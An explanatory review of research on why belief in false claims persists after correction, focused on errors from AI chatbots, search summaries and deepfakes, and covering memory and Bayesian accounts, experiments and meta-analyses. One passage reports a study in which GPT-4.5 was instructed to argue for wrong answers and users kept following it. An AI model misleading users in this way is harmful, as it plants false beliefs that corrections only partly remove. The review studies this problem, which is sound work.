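# Persistence of belief in false AI-generated claims after they are corrected

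## What it means for a false belief to outlast its correction

People sometimes keep reasoning from a claim after they learn and accept that it is false. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and for decades they studied it using invented news stories and human sources. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer source of misinformation (false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive). They produce invented facts, quotations and references as fluently as correct ones. Researchers have only recently begun to study whether these errors are harder to correct than human ones, and which corrections work.

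In Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about favourite dishes before moving on to health. Drew made false claims, including that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants then received a correction from a web page, a second chatbot with a doctor's title, or Drew itself. Belief in the false claims fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, and no source of correction was reliably more effective than another.

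Suppose that a week later one of these people plans meals for an anaemic relative. She remembers the correction and agrees with it, but she still puts spinach on the list three times because it is what comes to mind when she thinks of iron. The example is hypothetical, and Sen and Lee did not follow anyone past the session or ask for a decision that would draw on the belief. But it illustrates how a false belief can outlast its correction, which a fall in stated belief cannot rule out.

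### Four ways for a correction to fail

In the simplest case, a false belief persists because the correction never reaches the person who holds it. Late in 2024, the sales staff of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that an unusual number of customers were cancelling contracts. According to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), the former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had reached a settlement with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued the company, and the claim came from Google's AI. The customers acted sensibly on a belief that nobody had yet corrected.

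People also forget corrections. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, used the field's standard story, a warehouse fire told in fifteen short messages. The sixth message implies that someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and the thirteenth reveals that the closet was empty. Only a little over half of their online participants reported the correction when asked about it, against 95% in the comparable group of the laboratory study they were replicating. Connor Desai and Reimers suspect that many remembered it but misunderstood the question, so a memory check can also misclassify people.

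Some people receive the correction and remember it but don't believe it. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021) gave 403 Dutch speakers a news article about a fictional German hospital, and told half of them that the authorities had declared the article incorrect. On a scale from −5 (certainly not true) to 5 (certainly true), readers who saw this notice rated the article −0.18 on average, close to undecided, and the others rated it 0.28. A reader who thinks a damning article may well be accurate is being consistent in rating the hospital a little lower. The notice had a larger effect in a second study with 437 British residents and reworked materials (−1.43 against 1.76), but corrected readers were still, on average, far from certain that the article was false.

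The continued influence effect occurs when a person receives a correction, remembers it, and believes it, but still reasons from the false claim. It appears even when people have no motive to resist the correction, as the literature summary in *You don't have to tell a story!* notes. People have no personal stake in a story about a fictional warehouse, for example. Researchers disagree about whether the effect comes from a failure to update one's picture of the event or a failure of recall. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some studies of how people judge a person after hearing a false allegation and its withdrawal have found the effect, while others have not.

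To isolate the effect, a researcher needs to ask both direct and indirect questions. A direct question, such as "Was there paint in the closet?", measures whether the person accepts the correction. An indirect question, such as "What could have caused the explosions?", measures whether the claim still influences their reasoning, because people can answer it without noticing that they are relying on the paint. Sen and Lee asked only direct questions.

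Lingering trust in a source is different from lingering belief in a corrected claim. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), one group of students discussed four reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for the wrong answer every time. The students saw the right answer after each chat, yet on a fifth question they still adopted the model's answer 61% of the time, compared with roughly 40% expected from chance switching. They were still willing to listen to the model after the corrections, but its fifth answer was a new claim that nobody had corrected yet.

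### Three kinds of AI-generated falsehood

Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that chatbot errors differ from human misinformation because no belief or intention lies behind them, as when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The privacy of a chat probably matters as much for correction as the missing intention. Nobody else sees the exchange, so no fact-checker can find it, and the user has to discover the mistake from a later answer, another source or the consequences. The conversational format may also make people less skeptical. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which users set aside more of their usual doubts about machines as the chatbot became more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

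AI-written text that someone publishes is closer to ordinary misinformation. A person chooses it, often edits it, and shows it to many readers, who may not know that a machine drafted it. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) imitated this process in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. They asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Then they merged two of its responses and tidied the prose, as a propagandist might. A published text has fixed wording and a public location, so a correction can appear beside it. The Wolf River falsehood falls between a chat error and a publication, since no person decided to release it but several customers came across it.

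Deepfakes are AI-made video or audio that shows people saying or doing things they did not, and for most purposes AI-made footage of events can be grouped with them. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a clip of missiles raining down on Tel Aviv. *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026) counts the clip among hundreds of AI-generated videos on X during the fighting with Iran. Correcting a clip differs from correcting a sentence because viewers can accept that the footage is fake without learning that no missile fell. Similarly, a politician in a fabricated speech may really hold the views in it. Some of what looks like continued influence after a deepfake is corrected could therefore be a fair inference from an incomplete correction.

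### How much of the claim is left

"Still has some influence" is a weak statement, and comparing studies takes a number. The standard experiment supplies one, because it has three groups: people who meet the claim and its correction, people who meet the claim alone, and people who never meet the claim. The average judgement of this last group is the baseline. The share remaining is then

share remaining = (corrected − baseline) ÷ (uncorrected − baseline)

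Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree with a conclusion that the false claim supports. Those who never heard the claim average 3, those who heard it uncorrected average 6, and those who heard it and then the correction average 4. The claim raised the average rating by three points, and one point remains after the correction, so the share of its effect that remains is one third. A share of 0 means the correction removed the whole effect, 1 means it removed none of it, and a negative share means people ended up agreeing less with the conclusion than if they had never heard the claim.

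The formula is unreliable when the false claim barely changed belief. If the uncorrected group averages 3.3 and the corrected group 3.2, two thirds of the effect remains, but the original effect was only three tenths of a point, and noise could easily produce either number. The share is informative only alongside the size of the original effect.

How much of a false belief outlasts its correction also depends on the baseline. Sen and Lee measured each person before and after the correction but had no group that never saw the false statement, so nobody can compute the remaining share from their data. They drew their statements from common misconceptions, so many people who had never chatted with Drew would also have given spinach a high score. A participant who drops from 6 to 3 might be back at her original level of belief or still a point above it.

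In their second pair of experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers left out the never-told group because they expected hardly anyone to bring up paint or gas unprompted. They replaced it with readers who saw only the correction, which said that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had in fact been empty. When the questions offered fixed options, these readers relied on paint and gas about as much as readers who had first met them as fact, and both groups did so less than the uncorrected group. Measured against the correction-only readers, the share of the claim's influence that remained after correction is roughly zero. Measured against people who had never heard of the paint, it would probably be well above zero. A never-told baseline shows whether the whole episode has a lasting effect, while a correction-only baseline shows whether having once taken the claim as fact adds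 to that effect.

The hospital studies show what can go wrong when the baseline is each person's own earlier rating. Half the readers got a flattering article and half a damning one. In the first study, after the correction, readers of the damning article rated their general impression of the hospital 0.47 points lower than at the start, and readers of the flattering article rated it 0.53 points lower. In the second study the falls were 0.82 and 0.80. Van Huijstee and colleagues conclude that the effect of bad news persists after correction, while correcting praise backfires. But the two opposite stories were followed by almost the same drop, which could also happen if neither story had a lasting effect and everyone's ratings fell for another reason, perhaps because the hospital had featured in false news at all, or because people rate things lower the second time. A group that read nothing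 and rated the hospital twice would have shown how much of the drop came from rating it again.

### What "stickier" would have to mean

The usual suspicion is that AI errors are harder to correct than human ones. Correcting both and comparing how misled each group remains can't settle this, because people may not have believed the two errors equally before the correction. Jones and colleagues found in another of their experiments that participants took an AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65%. If people believe an AI error more at first, more of that belief may remain even when the correction works equally well.

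The table compares one invented result for a human error with two possible results for an AI error, all on the same 0 to 10 scale.

| Source of the claim | Never told | Uncorrected | Corrected | Points removed | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | one third |
| AI, case A | 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | one third |
| AI, case B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | two thirds |

In both AI cases, the corrected group ends up more misled than the group corrected after a human error. In case A, though, the AI error was twice as persuasive to begin with, and the correction removed the same fraction of its effect. Only in case B is the AI error stickier, meaning that a larger share of its effect remains after correction. Stickiness in this sense is a statistical interaction, in which the effect of the correction depends on the source of the error.

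The usual analysis of variance tests for interactions by comparing how many points a correction removes, not what share of the effect. It would therefore report an interaction in case A, where the correction would appear to work better on the AI error, and none in case B. The hospital studies partly resemble case B. Van Huijstee and colleagues found no interaction between the correction and the slant of the article, and inferred that corrections worked equally well on good and bad news and that the bad news had a larger effect to begin with. That is right in points, but subtracting the same number of points from a larger effect leaves a larger share of it behind. Both measures are valid, but a paper that reports only one can support either conclusion, depending on which it reports.

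Testing the claim properly requires four groups, which see either an AI or a human version of the same falsehood, with or without a correction. Computing the share of the belief that survives correction also requires a group that never saw the falsehood. If the two versions differ only in their byline, the experiment isolates the effect of what people think of the source. If a model writes one and a person writes the other, the results can also reflect differences in wording.

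Spearing and colleagues' second experiment had 620 participants in six groups, including a baseline group. It used one misleading article under either an AI or a human byline. The researchers debunked only the AI-byline version, correcting it afterwards and explaining what was wrong. Because no group saw the human-byline version debunked, the data can show how much of an AI-labelled falsehood survives debunking, but not whether a human-labelled one would have survived any less.

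One likely reason for gaps like this is that testing for an interaction takes many participants. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate carries the sampling noise of four group averages instead of the two in a simple comparison. Detecting it takes twice as many people in each group and twice as many groups, or about four times as many participants as detecting a simple difference of the same size. If AI errors are only somewhat more persistent, the interaction will be smaller than the effect of the correction itself, and detecting it will take even more participants.

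## Theories of why corrected claims keep their influence

Whether AI errors should be harder to correct than human ones depends on why any corrected claim keeps its influence. Most psychologists explain this influence through memory. People may fail to update their understanding of an event, remember a claim but not that it was false, or believe a claim because it is easy to read and remember. A smaller group of researchers argues that some of the influence is reasonable, because a person who does not fully trust a correction should keep some belief in the claim. Each explanation could be right in different cases, but the explanations imply that different features of an AI source should matter.

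### A picture of the event that still contains the claim

People who read about a warehouse fire build a mental picture of it, which psychologists call a situation model, from the text and their own inferences, such as that the owner was careless or that the insurer may refuse to pay. According to the model-updating account, a reader who is told that oil paint caused the fire makes the paint part of this picture and bases further inferences on it. A correction that removes the paint leaves the fire without a cause, and readers find an incomplete explanation unsatisfying. The reader therefore revises the picture only in part and later answers questions from a version that still contains the paint.

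This would explain why a correction that supplies a different cause generally works better than a bare denial, as *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reports in its review of the field. It may also explain the mixed results on false allegations against a person. *Did he or didn't he?* suggests that a withdrawn allegation may keep its influence only when it fits what else people have learned about the accused. Experiments on impressions of people tend to present unconnected facts, so none of the other facts depend on the allegation.

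Until recently all the evidence was of this indirect kind, because nobody had measured the situation models themselves. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, measured them in 435 people recruited online in the UK. Everyone read a report about a waterworks that stopped drawing water from a river full of dead fish. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and later another man said there was no evidence against the company. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation, such as how dangerous the water would be to drink. Their answers showed how far their picture of the event included a guilty company. Each man was either a journalist, presented with an example of his truthful reporting, or a blogger, presented with an example of his misleading reporting. Half of the participants learned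 this just before reading each man's statement, and the other half only after answering the questions about it. After 45 minutes of other tasks, participants rated conclusions such as that the company should take responsibility.

The men's credibility affected only readers who knew about it in advance. For these readers, a credible accuser strengthened later agreement with the accusation (a standardised effect of 0.35, where 0 would mean no effect), and a credible retractor weakened it by about as much (−0.32). For readers who learned only afterwards who the men were, the effects were 0.03 and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, even though they had the information long before the final ratings. The accuser's credibility also appeared to influence agreement entirely through the measured situation models. Hey and colleagues take these results as strong support for the view that continued influence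 begins while people are building and revising their picture of the event.

Other results from the experiment fit the account less well. About three quarters of the effect of the retractor's credibility did not operate through the revised situation model. Among readers who knew the sources in advance, the picture they had formed before the retraction predicted their final judgements about as well as the one they held afterwards, which suggests that they kept both versions. Hey and colleagues manipulated credibility rather than the situation models, so the link between model and judgement is a correlation between answers to two related sets of questions. Because every participant read both the accusation and the retraction, nobody can calculate what share of the accusation's influence remained.

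On this account, an error is hard to correct when an explanation depends on it. An invented date that nothing else depends on should be easy to correct, whatever its source, but a false cause should be hard to correct. Chatbots supply many causes because people ask them why things happen and get connected, detailed explanations. Fluent wording and the lack of a motive to mislead should make little difference on their own. A chatbot's reputation for knowledge should matter if readers know of it from the start, because they will then build the claim more firmly into their understanding of what happened.

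In the experiment, an accuser whose credibility was not stated persuaded readers about as well as the credible journalist did. Readers may likewise trust AI text that carries no label, and a label added after they have read the story may come too late to reduce its influence.

### Recall of the claim without its "false" tag

A second memory account assumes that the correction works when the person reads it, but that she later fails to recall it. She stores both the claim and the correction, which attaches something like a "false" tag to the claim. According to Ecker and colleagues, the claim can come to mind without the tag, but the tag cannot come to mind without the claim. Recognising something as familiar is quick and effortless, while remembering where one read it and what came next takes a deliberate search. When asked about iron, the person thinks of spinach at once. She would also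 remember the correction if she searched for it, but she already has an answer and does not search.

Several findings fit this account. Continued influence grows with delay, participants' age and repetition of the false claim. Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2022) cite work in which people believed false claims less when they remembered the corrections. A few brain-imaging studies reviewed by Ecker and colleagues link continued influence to brain activity while people answer questions about the event, not while they read the correction. Those studies also suggest that people actively recollect the claim rather than merely find it familiar, which fits poorly with the two-speed version of the account.

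The results from the late-disclosure groups in Hey and colleagues' experiment are evidence that retrieval does not fully explain why corrected claims keep their influence. These participants could have used what they knew about the two men when they made their final ratings, but it made no difference. They may have forgotten it, though. The researchers showed the descriptions of the men again when they asked for credibility ratings at the end, so the credibility ratings could not show whether participants still remembered the descriptions.

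Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, looked for the effect while people were still reading. They tracked the eye movements of 74 students in Australia who read 12 pairs of short news passages. The first passage gave a cause for an event, such as arson for a bushfire. The second either left that cause uncorrected, replaced it with another (lightning), or replaced it and reminded readers that early reports had blamed arson. Readers spent longer on a second passage that contained a correction, even after adjusting for its length, but less time on the details around the correction. On a scale from 0 to 1, their reliance on the original cause averaged 0.70 with no correction, 0.55 with a correction and 0.49 with a correction and a reminder. The reminder also raised the proportion of answers that mentioned the change of cause from 32% to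 53%.

Both memory accounts can explain why reminders help. Seeing the claim and the correction together lets readers revise their picture of the event, and it also strengthens the link between the claim and the tag marking it as false. Wong and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against model updating, because students with more working memory (the capacity to briefly hold and manipulate information) relied on the false cause just as much as the others, and revising a situation model should draw on that capacity. This inference is weak because the two halves of each working-memory test agreed poorly, with reliabilities of 0.31 and 0.35, and such noisy measures could easily hide a real relationship. However, corrections worked better for more proficient readers, as expected if continued influence comes from failing to build a coherent new picture. The study also had no group that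 never read the false cause, so it shows that reminders reduce reliance on that cause but not how much reliance remains.

A preprint, *To be continued*, questions whether memory explains the effect. In six experiments with 1,446 participants, people frequently relied on claims that they recognised as misleading, and gave the claims' relevance and explanatory value as reasons. The preprint proposes that people weigh mental effort against uncertainty, and that they can prefer a discredited explanation because it takes little effort and leaves less unexplained. This account keeps the model-updating idea that people dislike a gap, but does not assume that they have failed to encode or retrieve anything. A well-known weakness of asking people for their reasons afterwards is that they may invent a sensible reason for something they did without thinking.

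If corrected claims keep their influence because people recall the claim without recalling that it was false, the circumstances of the correction should matter. When a chatbot corrects itself a moment later, users see the claim and the correction together and should remember that the claim was false. Often, however, they learn the truth days later from a page that doesn't mention the chat, and nothing prompts them to connect the two. Confident detail should make the problem worse, because each detail is another cue that can bring the claim to mind. The chatbot's reputation for knowledge and its lack of a motive to deceive should not affect whether people recall that the claim was false.

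### Familiar and fluent claims that feel true

People also judge truth by how a claim feels. Ecker and colleagues list three cues: familiarity, fluency (how easily a message is read and understood) and cohesion (how well its parts fit with what the person already remembers). Repetition strengthens all three, so people find a claim more believable the second time they encounter it. This illusory truth effect can last for months. Even people who know that deer meat is called venison find the sentence "Deer meat is called veal" more believable on a second reading.

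The familiarity account holds that a correction usually has to repeat the claim, and so makes it more familiar. The details of the correction fade, while the feeling of having heard the claim before remains. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2024 review, presents this account as complementary to the other memory accounts, and it does overlap with the retrieval account. But in the retrieval account a person recalls the claim without the tag marking it as false, whereas here she recalls no details and takes the ease of processing the claim as evidence that it is true.

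The strong version of this idea predicts that repeating a claim to correct it will backfire. Wong and colleagues instead found that reminders repeating the false cause reduced reliance on it. However, they tested the students right after each block of four stories, when the corrections were still fresh, and any backfire from familiarity should appear after the corrections have faded. A weaker version, in which fluency raises belief at first and some of that increase survives the correction, remains plausible.

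Of the four accounts, this one depends most on how AI text is written. A chatbot's answer is grammatical and well organised, and its invented details usually agree with each other, so an AI error should start with an advantage over a clumsily worded human one. Because this advantage comes from the text, the same words should have as much influence under a human byline, and experiments that change only the byline are a useful test. The source's reputation for knowledge or lack of motive should have no effect through this route. A correction written by a chatbot should have the same advantage as the error.

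### Reasonable doubt about the correction

In *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, Connor Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020) argue that a corrected claim's remaining influence need not be a mistake, although memory accounts tend to treat it as one. Someone who hears a claim and then its denial has conflicting testimony and usually can't be certain which statement is right.

Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain contractor has been sued for fraud, which is odds of 1 to 9. A chatbot tells her that the contractor has been sued, and she considers this answer six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, she should multiply the odds by six, which gives 6 to 9, or 40%. Then a friend in the building trade tells her there was no lawsuit, and she considers this denial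 four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. She divides the odds by four, which gives 1.5 to 9, or 14%.

Her belief is now 14%, 4 points above where it started, although she has remembered all the evidence and weighed it correctly. The answer raised her belief by 30 points, so about one seventh of that increase remains. It remains because the denial was weaker evidence than the answer. A denial six times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would have brought her back to 10%, and a stronger one would have taken her lower.

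How much of the false belief remains also depends on how much she trusted the chatbot. If she thinks it is twelve times as likely to give this answer when the answer is true as when it is false, her belief rises to 57%, and the same denial lowers it to 25%. In this case, about a third of the increase remains. An AI error could therefore persist more than a human one simply because people trust the source more, which would not show that they process corrections of AI errors differently.

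*Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Desai and Pilditch, 2019), an earlier conference paper on the same idea, compares this reasoning with what people do. The researchers gave 101 people four short news reports, such as a police officer's account of an accident, in which the claim was retracted by its original source or by someone else, or never made. Participants estimated how reliable the sources were and how likely each was to make an erroneous statement. The researchers fed the average estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which things depend on which, with a probability for each link. In the network, belief in the claim stayed above its starting point after the retraction, and the reliability of the sources fell. When two reports conflict, at least one source must be wrong, so the conflict reduces trust in the sources as well as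 belief in the claim.

The network also allowed for dependence between sources, since a second source usually knows what the first one said. Madsen and colleagues argue that this dependence is common, because a correction often comes from the same newspaper or office as the error, and that ignoring it makes people look less rational than they are.

Participants only partly matched the network. They showed the usual continued influence on statements that tested their understanding of the story indirectly, and they rated sources as less reliable when those sources contradicted themselves or each other. But when asked directly how likely the claim was, they gave lower estimates than the network recommended, so by that measure they gave up the claim too readily. This benchmark is uncertain, because the researchers inferred the starting belief from another group's answers instead of measuring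 it. Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) report that many participants held the assumptions under which continued influence is rational, but that very few carried out the full calculation.

Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, measured the starting belief directly. They asked 200 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, how likely it was that a fictional politician had taken a bribe. Participants answered before one prosecutor accused him, after the accusation, and again after a second prosecutor denied it. Belief rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and then returned to baseline, whether or not participants shared the politician's party. The final answers did not differ detectably from the predictions of a Bayesian network built from each person's own estimates. But they asked only about the bribe itself, which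 could miss a lingering influence on other judgements. Because the initial rise was only 8 points, any remaining effect would also be hard to detect.

For an AI source, the rational account is mostly about trust. An answer is stronger evidence when its source has a reputation for knowledge and no visible motive. The homeowner might discount the same accusation from a rival contractor. Fluent wording and confident detail should count only as far as they indicate accuracy. They often do in human writing, since detail usually takes some research, but a language model can produce detail without any. A user who judges its answers as if a person had written them will give them too much weight, and a false claim will keep more influence after the correction. The same trust can help when the chatbot corrects the error, although a chatbot that contradicts itself gives the user a reason to trust both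 of its statements less.

### Denying a claim and removing its support

The friend's denial gave the homeowner a reason to think the contractor had not been sued. A different kind of correction would tell her that the chatbot had made up the lawsuit and had no evidence for it. The philosopher John Pollock called the first kind of reason a rebutting defeater and the second an undercutting defeater. In his best-known example, someone sees an object that looks red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. Learning about the light removes their reason for thinking the object is red, without giving them a reason to think it isn't.

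In the numerical example, an answer with no basis is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 instead of 6, the odds return to 1 to 9, and the homeowner's belief should return to 10%, however much she trusted the chatbot. If her friend also denies the claim, that denial applies to the original odds and should lower her belief below 10%.

| Correction | Answer six times likelier if true | Answer twelve times likelier if true |
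|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 57% |
| Denial, four times likelier if the claim is false | 14% | 25% |
| Proof that the answer had no evidence behind it | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 3% | 3% |

Even after an undercutting correction, it can be reasonable to keep some of the added belief. If the homeowner is only 80% sure that the chatbot made the lawsuit up, her belief should end at 16%, an average that gives 80% weight to 10% and 20% weight to 40%. A chatbot's guess may also be some evidence. If she thinks that even an unsupported answer from this chatbot is 1.5 times as likely when it is true as when it is false, her belief should end at 14%, the same figure the denial left her with.

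Some evidence suggests that people respond badly to corrections that undercut the reason for believing a claim. A Bayesian reasoner reaches the same belief whichever order the evidence arrives in, so learning that an accuser is unreliable should weaken the accusation equally whether it comes before or after. Hey and colleagues' readers used that information only when it came first. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, compared a plain correction with corrections that attributed the false claim to deliberate deception or to an honest mistake. Their first experiment found no evidence that either explanation helped. However, the plain correction had already identified the claim as false, so the experiment did not test either explanation as an undercutting reason on its own.

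In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that undercutting might fail even for sensible people because people do not keep track of what their beliefs rest on. He was discussing debriefing experiments such as the one in *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980). Participants read two case studies suggesting that people who take risks make better firefighters, or worse ones, and some of them wrote an explanation of the link. The researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious, but many went on believing in the link. By the debriefing, Harman thought, a participant might have come up with other reasons why bold firefighters would do well, and no longer see that her belief began with the invented cases. He did not think this unreasonable, because nobody could remember the grounds for everything they believe. In his view, a person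 has to give up a belief only when she thinks its grounds were bad, not merely because she has forgotten them.

Suppose a year passes and the homeowner still thinks there is a 40% chance that the contractor was sued, but has forgotten where she heard it. Learning that her chatbot invents lawsuits leaves her at 40%, because she no longer connects the belief with the chatbot. Her friend's denial still lowers her estimate to 14%, because it is about the contractor. Undercutting therefore removes more of the claim's influence than rebutting only if she remembers the source. People who ask a chatbot dozens of questions a week are likely to forget where many of the answers came from, so there is reason to doubt that general warnings about unreliable chatbots will correct beliefs people already hold.

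### Why AI errors might be especially hard to reverse

Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued in 2023 that false beliefs acquired from generative AI will be unusually difficult to correct. Their argument draws on several findings about how people learn:

1. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when they learn from someone who seems confident and knowledgeable. Even young children learn better from a speaker who asserts knowledge of the subject.
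2. Human speakers reveal their doubts by saying "I think", by hesitating and by correcting themselves. Generative models produce fluent, confident answers without these signals.
3. People readily see intentions in things that have none, including simple shapes moving around in an animation. They will therefore tend to treat a model as a knowledgeable agent, and exaggerated marketing encourages them.
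4. The more often people meet a false statement, the more firmly they believe it, even when it contradicts what they know. Companies that build models into search engines and phones increase the number of encounters.
5. People turn to a chatbot when they are uncertain, which is when they are most open to learning. An answer settles the question for them whether or not it is correct, their curiosity drops, and they give later evidence less weight.

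Kidd and Birhane conclude that developers cannot rely on finding and fixing bad outputs after release, because fixing the model does not correct the beliefs of people who already accepted those outputs.

Most of these premises concern how strongly people initially believe an AI error. The finding by Jones and colleagues that participants took an AI advisor's answer more often than a human's fits them well. But stronger initial belief does not necessarily mean that a larger share of it remains after correction. Only the last premise, about curiosity, directly predicts a larger remaining share, because it holds that people discount the correction itself.

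As the homeowner's case showed, greater trust can also produce a larger share. One way to tell whether trust is responsible or people have stopped attending to new evidence would be to prove to them, soon after the answer, that it had no basis. If trust is responsible, belief should return to its starting level, however much they trusted the chatbot. If they have stopped attending to new evidence, much of the belief should remain.

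The premise about curiosity also applies to any answer that a person asked for, such as a doctor's or a librarian's. It distinguishes chatbots less from human advisors than from the standard laboratory task, in which participants read about a warehouse fire they never wondered about. The premise about missing signals of doubt is more specific to AI, but it describes the chatbots of early 2023, and developers can train a model to express uncertainty. Kidd and Birhane relied mainly on studies of how people learn from one another and from repeated statements. They did not report an experiment that gave people the same false answer from a person and from a machine and then corrected it.

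## Laboratory experiments on correcting human misinformation

Judging whether false claims from AI are unusually hard to correct requires knowing how hard it is to correct false claims from people. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by giving people an invented story, retracting part of it, and asking questions that could lead them to rely on the retracted part. In the larger recent experiments, corrections usually remove more than half of a false claim's effect on judgement, and occasionally all of it. Some smaller experiments found no reliable reduction.

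### The warehouse fire

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow used a story about a warehouse fire in a 1988 experiment. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted it to test whether a false claim misleads people before the correction arrives or afterwards. They gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about the fire, one to a page, and told them not to turn back. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that there were cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a storage closet. One of these groups read on the next page that the report was wrong and the closet had been empty. The other read this only in the twelfth message, after learning of features of the fire that paint and gas would explain. The third group read in the fifth message that the closet was empty and never read about any paint.

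The students then wrote down what they remembered, worked on something unrelated for ten minutes, and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts and ten for inferences, such as why the fire was so intense or why an insurer might refuse to pay. Two final questions checked whether the student had noticed a correction.

A coder who did not know each student's group counted every mention of paint or gas that the student did not also deny. Students who read the correction immediately averaged 3.5 mentions, those who read it late averaged 2.7, and those who never saw the claim averaged 1.0. Everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group remembered the correction. Excluding the few who forgot it did not change the pattern.

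The gap between 3.5 and 2.7 is small enough to be chance, so the experiment showed no benefit from correcting the claim immediately. The students who read the correction at once had hardly any time to build on the claim beforehand, so Johnson and Seifert infer that people can still use a claim to make sense of later information after reading that it is false. The third group's average of 1.0 also bears on Connor Desai and Reimers's decision to do without a never-told group, because these students brought up paint or gas unprompted about once each. The later experiments may have used stricter coding rules, though.

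Johnson and Seifert named the continued influence effect in a 1994 paper with five experiments. In the first, the corrected and never-told groups differed by 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, repeated that experiment online in French with 44 people. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to each of six inference questions. Readers who had seen the paint claim and its correction gave 21.7 of the 60 points to answers that fitted the claim, and readers who had never seen it gave 15.8. An even spread would give 15, so the never-told readers were close to guessing. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. The replication succeeded, but the true effect could be tiny or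 nearly as large as first reported.

Connor Desai and Reimers, in their experiments on explaining the origins of an error, counted the people who remembered a correction and still used the false claim, which group averages do not show. Among people who read the fire story with a plain correction, 27% recalled the correction and still blamed the paint or gas in at least one of seven answers. In a second experiment, with only about 20 people per group, the figure was 65%. That experiment added a message saying that industrial fires often involve flammable substances, which may have prompted some of these answers. It also included a van crash story with the same structure and the same kind of correction, in which the false claim was that the driver had been drinking. The figure for that story was 22%.

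### Beliefs that survive a debriefing

Social psychologists had earlier found a similar problem when they deceived participants and then told them the truth. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high-school students and later 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. They told each participant that she had done well or badly, then revealed that they had assigned the result in advance and at random. The participants accepted this, but the false scores still affected how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the whole session, including the debriefing, also kept their first impressions.

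Telling people that a score was random is an undercutting correction, which removes the reason to believe a claim without denying the claim. The closest parallel with AI is a user who learns that a chatbot had no basis for praising her essay. In principle, her opinion of the essay should return to what it was before the praise.

Ross and colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing, in which they explained to participants how such impressions can persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. This generally removed the participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

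### How large the effects are on average

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ widely on how much of a false claim's effect remains after a correction. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Measured in standard deviations, the false claims moved people's judgements by 2.41 to 3.08, corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33, and an effect of 0.75 to 1.06 remained. The remaining effect is about a third of the original, but this share is only a rough guide. The three figures come from different comparisons, so the parts removed and remaining do not add up to the original effect.

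*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a much smaller effect remaining after correction than *Debunking* did. The remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). A plausible reason for the difference is that the experiments in *Debunking* used claims with very large initial effects. Even a good correction can leave a large effect when the claim first moved people by two or three standard deviations.

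The effect of corrections on belief is better established than the amount of false belief that remains afterward. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) reports an average effect of r = 0.35 across 65 studies, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. The effect was 0.48 for misinformation that researchers had made up and 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation, perhaps because people have opinions about real claims and many have heard them several times. Corrections also had less effect in politics (0.15) and marketing (0.18) than in health (0.27).

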